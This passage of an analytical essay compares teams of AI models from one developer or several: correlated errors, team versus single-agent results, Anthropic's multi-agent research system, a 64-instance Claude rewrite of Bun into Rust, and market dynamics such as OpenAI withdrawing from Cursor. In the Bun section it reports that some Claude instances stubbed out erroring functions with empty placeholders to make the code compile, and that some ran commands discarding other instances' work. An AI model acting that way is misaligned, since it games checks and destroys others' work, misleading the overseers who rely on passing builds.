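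But an owner would use the better of the two models, so mixed teams should be compared with that model rather than with the average. By that standard, three of the four mixed methods still gained 0.3 to 2.4 points, but the fourth lost 1.7. *PACE* (2026) makes the same criticism and adds that the table of mixed results contains no figures for repeated sampling. Zhang and colleagues give such figures for GPT-4o mini elsewhere. On the seven benchmarks where a vote among answers is possible, repeated sampling averaged 80.4% and the best mixed debate averaged 80.0%. Across all nine benchmarks, a single step-by-step answer from GPT-4o mini averaged 77.0%, compared with 76.7% for the best mixed debate.

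The results for that debate method also suggest why the experiments disagree. The table orders the nine benchmarks by the gap between the two models' scores when each debated only with copies of itself.

| Benchmark | Gap between the two models, in points | Mixed team compared with the better model's team |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1.2 | +1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 2.1 | −0.8 |
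| AGIEval, entrance exams | 2.1 | +5.8 |
| HumanEval, programming | 4.7 | +7.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, harder general knowledge | 5.7 | +2.2 |
| GSM8K, simple mathematics | 6.6 | −0.3 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 9.9 | −1.1 |
| MBPP, programming | 15.5 | −2.2 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 18.1 | −4.3 |

Mixing helped in four of the five cases where the gap was under 6 points and in none of the cases with a larger gap. A second debate method shows the same pattern with one exception. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance, but the size of the gap seems to matter more than the subject, since mixing helped on one programming test and hurt on the other. In Li and colleagues' first experiment, the best model scored almost 28 points higher than the worst, so the copies' win is not surprising.

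### How different are separately built models?

Mixing is also less useful if models from different companies make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 349 models on one set of questions, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on another set, the figures were 60% and 33%. The questions may explain part of the agreement, since some wrong answers are tempting to anyone.

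In the larger group, models agreed about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and about 8 points more often if they shared a basic architecture, so most of the agreement must have other causes. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

These percentages are not the r in the formula, but a third experiment gives a closer estimate. In it, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The errors of two different models, measured against human ratings, had a correlation of around 0.65. At that level, averaging ten different models would leave nearly 70% of the variance of a single model's error. The real correlation may be lower, because an odd rating by the human makes all the models look wrong in the same direction.

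More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If this continues, outside models will come closer to the owner's model in quality as they improve, but they will have less to add. An outside model would be most worth hiring if it had learned from data the others never saw, such as a customer's private records.

Shared mistakes also make checking less reliable. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it gave less accurate models too much credit, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared errors as correct. An owner who asks one copy to check another's work would probably have the same problem, so an outside checker might be worth paying for even if the copies do all the original work.

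### Variety an owner can make for itself

An owner can imitate some of the honeybees' variety by giving copies different instructions, roles or documents. The copies still share a training history, so an owner who needs a different one has to train a separate model or get access to someone else's.

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) distinguishes between these sources by comparing teams of identical agents with teams whose agents have different personas (such as an expert mathematician), different models, or both. With the same number of calls, varied teams did better than larger teams of identical agents. But the score for identical agents is an average over three models, so an owner who already knew which model was best would gain less from variety than this comparison suggests.

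Separately trained forks of one base model vary more than copies given different instructions, and they don't require a model from another lineage. Ye and colleagues, for example, combined Qwen's general and programming models. But none of these experiments compares a team of such forks with a team of equally good models from other lineages, which is the comparison an owner would most need before deciding whether to buy one.

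The benefit of variety also depends on how the team chooses its answer. If one member is right and four others agree on the same wrong answer, a vote will discard the right answer, but a good judge could still pick it. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) found that a varied team did much better than a uniform one when a judge chose among the answers, and no better when the team voted. With a poor judge, variety made the results worse. The paper also found preliminary evidence that adding a cheaper, weaker model could improve the final answer, presumably because a good judge can ignore its bad answers and keep the occasional good one. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a model wrote a new answer based on all six drafts, so a bad draft could still make the final answer worse.

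Debate adds little to the benefit of mixing different models. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 230 mixed teams of small models on mathematics and general knowledge. Teams of three models that debated for three rounds did no better than a vote among nine separate answers from the same models. On the knowledge tasks, some weak and middling teams beat their best member's single answer by 10 points or more, but only in 19 combinations of team and task. An owner who wants a second opinion may therefore need only an outsider's answer rather than a long collaboration, which would keep transaction costs down.

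Mixed teams can also save money. In *Dr. MAS* (2026), a team of three Qwen models, each with 7 billion weights, searched for information and answered questions. Replacing the two that searched and answered with Llama models of 3 billion weights, while keeping the Qwen model that checked the work, cut the cost by 41.8% with almost no loss in performance. The replacements came from a different company but were also smaller, and their size probably explains most of the saving. An owner with a good small model of its own might have saved as much without Llama.

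### When any team beats a single agent

Teams also use computing to communicate, so working together has to help enough to make up for it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six types of work, including finance, software and web research. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and gave the teams and single agents the same amount of computing. On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results varied greatly.

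Teams did best at financial analysis. With a coordinator in charge, their average score rose about 81%, from 0.349 to 0.631. One agent could study regulation and news, another company filings, and a third operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent at planning tasks in the game *Minecraft*, where each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted it. A team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check the inventory, although both took almost no effort, and spent much of its budget on messages. Agents that worked without communicating did worst, scoring 0.170 compared with 0.568 for a single agent.

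Adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is rough, since the statistical model behind it explained about 37% of the variation in results it hadn't been fitted to. Newer models have since overtaken the strongest ones in the study, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the threshold applies to these newer models, teams will help with fewer of the study's tasks, but people will also give the models harder tasks.

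*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a similar result for a team whose procedures had been automatically improved. With the same number of model calls, the team's success rate was only 1.5 percentage points above that of a single agent improved in the same way, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the team was given two to three times as much computing, the two tied at 73.9%.

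As in the patchwork example, instances of one model could fill every role in the finance team. A second lineage would have to add something more, such as better judgement about company filings or access to records the owner's copies had never seen.

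## What deployed systems and AI markets show

AI companies already sell systems in which several instances of their own models share a job. Researchers often held the computing budget fixed in the laboratory comparisons, but a company can use more computing on a team as long as customers will pay for the better answer.

### A research team from one company

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the research feature of the company's assistant, Claude. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 plans how to answer a user's question. It then starts other agents, typically three to five at a time, which run another model, Claude Sonnet 4. Each searches for one part of the answer in its own context window and sends back the important findings. The lead agent combines the findings or orders more searches, and a final agent adds the citations.

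On Anthropic's internal test, a team of AI agents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 working alone. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answer by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

Much of the gain probably comes from extra computing. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat, and a team uses about 15 times as many. A team therefore costs nearly four times as much as a single agent at the same price per token. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in results. Anthropic says the teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens.

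But an owner can't always give one agent four times as many tokens, because its context window fills up. The lead agent saves its plan separately in case its own window overflows. Extra instances let the system read more than a single instance could, even if none is better than the others at any part of the work.

Early versions of the system coordinated badly. The lead agent sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. When it gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an answer format, guidance on sources and clear limits. None of the agents had anything to gain from duplicating another's work, which supports Rohin Shah's point that copies with the same aims still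 have to understand the plan. These are internal coordination costs of the kind Coase described, although here better instructions reduced them.

Opus and Sonnet may come from separate training runs, which would make them two lineages in the strict sense. Either way, Anthropic owns both, and neither has to bargain with the other. The trade in this system is between Anthropic and its customers, who provide information as well as money. Anthropic points out that an agent searching the web for something that exists only in a company's Slack messages is bound to fail. A customer who wants answers about its own affairs has to connect the system to its files.

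### Sixty-four copies and one engineer

In 2025, Anthropic thought most coding tasks were a poor fit for such teams because those tasks have fewer parts that agents can work on at the same time. Less than a year later, the engineer Jarred Sumner had up to 64 instances of Claude working at once to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. A pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did much of the translation. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that the work took about 50 automated workflows and 11 days. He isn't a neutral observer, since he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

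Translation was unusually easy to divide. Bun consisted of 1,448 Zig files, and an instance could work on one file without waiting for most of the others. Its developers had also written a very large set of tests in a third language, so the same tests could check the new version. After the first draft, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflows divided among the instances.

For each piece of work, one instance wrote the code, two looked for faults in it and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner thinks an instance reviewing its own code is biased towards accepting it, much as a human author would be. The roles differed only in their instructions and in what each instance could see, so dividing the labour required no retraining and any instance could have taken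 any role.

The first attempt to translate all the files went wrong after about two minutes. The instances were sharing one working folder, and some ran commands that hid or discarded the others' changes. Sumner banned those commands and divided the instances among four folders. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, some instances replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the replacements stopped within a few hours. He spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows and correcting problems like these.

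At Anthropic's posted prices, the work up to the merge cost around $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year. If each engineer cost $200,000, the copies did the job for a little over a quarter of the price, not counting Sumner's own time. But he says Bun would never have stopped other work for a year and would have kept fixing its bugs one by one. Without the copies, nobody would have done this job, so they didn't take it from an outside contractor.

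Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version of Bun since a June 2026 release. Willison (2026) checked his own copy and found a Bun version number newer than any official release, which supports the claim.

The translation introduced 19 known faults, a small number for a change of a million lines, and all have since been fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked for errors also did necessary work, which was lost because Rust removes that type of check from the finished program. Copies of one model might all overlook this sort of mistake, since models from one company tend to share errors. Apart from what Sumner read himself, only Claude reviewed the code, so we can't tell whether another company's model would have caught more.

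The project also depended on outsiders for things other than skilled work. It ran on a machine rented from Amazon and used a language that other people had designed. The copies did not try to replace Bun's JavaScript engine, which comes from Apple's Safari browser. Having 64 programmers available on demand doesn't make it worth rewriting everything that others already provide.

### Specialists from the same developer

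Developers also sell specialized versions of their models. The research organization Epoch AI scores several of them on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February 2026, scored 155.9, compared with 153.8 for the general model GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Four weeks after the coding model, OpenAI released the general model GPT-5.4, which scored 156.2. On this index, the coding model led OpenAI's general models by only 2.1 points, and for only four weeks.

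The Chinese company Moonshot released a coding model, Kimi K2.7 Code, about eight weeks after its general model, Kimi K2.6. On a general index, the coding model scored 150.1 and the general model 151.4. The difference is too small to show whether the coding model lost a little breadth in exchange for better programming, since its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 147 to 156. A general index also doesn't measure how much customers gained in coding.

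OpenAI also sells two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, mini and nano, which scored 149.0 and 146.5. Mini came within about a point of the full GPT-5, released seven months earlier. A customer could therefore combine cheap and expensive models from OpenAI alone.

### Short leads at the top

The universal-learner argument relies partly on the claim that the leading general models are best at nearly everything. Which model leads has changed often. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, Epoch AI counted 17 changes at the top of its index after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for about a year, and the longest lead since, by OpenAI's o1, was just over three months.

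Some of the seventeen changes of model were between models from the same developer. A later list from Epoch AI includes seven record-setting reasoning models between September 2024 and October 2025, six of them from OpenAI. The exception was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led for 16 days before OpenAI's o3 overtook it. A customer who bought only from OpenAI would have had access to the top-scoring model for nearly all of that time.

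Some of the changes in the lead also depend on very small differences. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, giving Anthropic its first lead in about two years. Epoch AI's table from early July puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, which is effectively a tie. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5.5 Pro had risen by about two points since its May table, although the model had been out since April.

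The table below lists the best-scoring model from each of six developers in the early July table, with the range Epoch AI considers plausible. Newer models have since replaced the leaders.

| Developer | Model | Released in 2026 | Score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 161.3 | 158.4 to 170.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June | 161.0 | 158.2 to 169.2 |
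| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 155.1 | 152.5 to 163.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April | 154.6 | 151.1 to 162.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | May | 153.2 | 150.8 to 160.4 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | June | 152.7 | 149.0 to 159.7 |

If developers were settling into lasting specialties, we would expect one company to stay ahead in chemistry, for example, through several generations of models while another stayed ahead in law. A single combined score could hide this pattern. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* found different leaders on different kinds of task, but the gain from switching between them was small. It also compared them at only one point in time, so the same companies might not lead in the same subjects next year. This evidence doesn't rule out lasting specialties, but brief leads seem to explain more of it.

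### Models that anyone can copy

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone with enough hardware run, copy and retrain them. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. Edwards and Emberson (2026) note in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that this is slightly more than the three months estimated in October 2025.

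These estimates compare models that customers can use, but a closed developer can use its own models before releasing them. Sumner began translating Bun in early May 2026, about five weeks before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Five weeks of private use is a considerable advantage when the typical lead lasts seven weeks.

The lag also differs between subjects. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a test of understanding furniture assembly from photographs. The second figure is rough because the test uses only 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture. Open models are therefore relatively better at some tasks than at others, but comparative advantage alone won't keep them in use on hardware that can run any model.

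Open-weight models limit what leading developers can charge, much as open-source ems would limit a leading clan's prices in Hanson's forecast. They also spread one model lineage among many owners, who may still have something to sell each other.

### A supplier that left

Cursor, a coding tool from the company Anysphere, lets programmers choose among different models. Its menu is evidence that customers value having a choice, but it doesn't show how often they switch or why. A programmer might use a cheap model for small edits and an expensive one for difficult bugs, and one company could supply both. The menu also makes it easier to switch to whichever company has the best model at the time, without learning a new tool.

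In June 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, for $60 billion in shares. SpaceX had already combined with xAI, the developer of the Grok models. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and was training a model with Cursor. The journalists Shah and Kalia report that SpaceX completed the purchase in August.

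OpenAI then decided to stop supplying Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), dated August 28, proposes to end access on November 12 and rules out providing future models. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI says it can't be confident SpaceX will follow its terms, citing the conduct of Twitter and xAI, which are both now part of SpaceX. It alleges that Twitter broke a contract with it after Elon Musk bought the company, and says Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

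OpenAI has a commercial reason too, since its own coding agent, Codex, competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes access to models as a means of competing and predicts that model developers will tie their models more closely to their own coding tools. IDC, a market research firm, can't know how much each motive mattered.

The models were no less useful to Cursor's customers than before, but the owner on the other side of the contract had changed, which made it harder to ensure that the buyer kept to the terms. A buyer that develops its own models is especially hard to police, because it could train them on the answers it receives. A's owner had a similar reason for refusing to put A's weights on B's hardware.

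The risk of such a refusal also affects the choice between retraining a fork and using an outsider. Suppose the outsider charges $1.01 per task and an in-house fork costs $1.05. If there is a 10% chance that the outsider withdraws and the buyer has to pay $1.60 for a hurried replacement, the outsider's expected cost rises to about $1.07, and the buyer is better off with its own fork. SpaceX had begun training a model with Cursor before OpenAI announced its decision, so the decision can't have been the original reason for the training, but it makes having that model more valuable.

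Cursor's loss may be smaller than it appears. OpenAI gave 11 weeks' notice, which is longer than most models have stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index, so the models Cursor loses in November may no longer be the best available. Losing access to later models will probably matter more. IDC notes that programmers can keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own accounts. They would then buy from OpenAI directly instead of through Cursor.

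### Why there are still several developers

The cost of dealing with rivals is only one of the factors that shape this market. The people and companies that own these models decide whether the models work together. Investors have put enormous sums into competing developers, each of which hopes to keep its own customers. Antitrust law can stop the largest developers from merging. Epoch AI's table includes both American and Chinese companies, whose governments might object to a merger even if the companies wanted one. The number of lineages on sale today is therefore weak evidence of how many an economy of copied minds would need.

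Ownership can also become more concentrated without any change in what the models can do. If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, the combined company could keep both model families and send each job to whichever did it better. Customers would still benefit from any difference between the models, but they would have one fewer company to turn to if they disliked the price.
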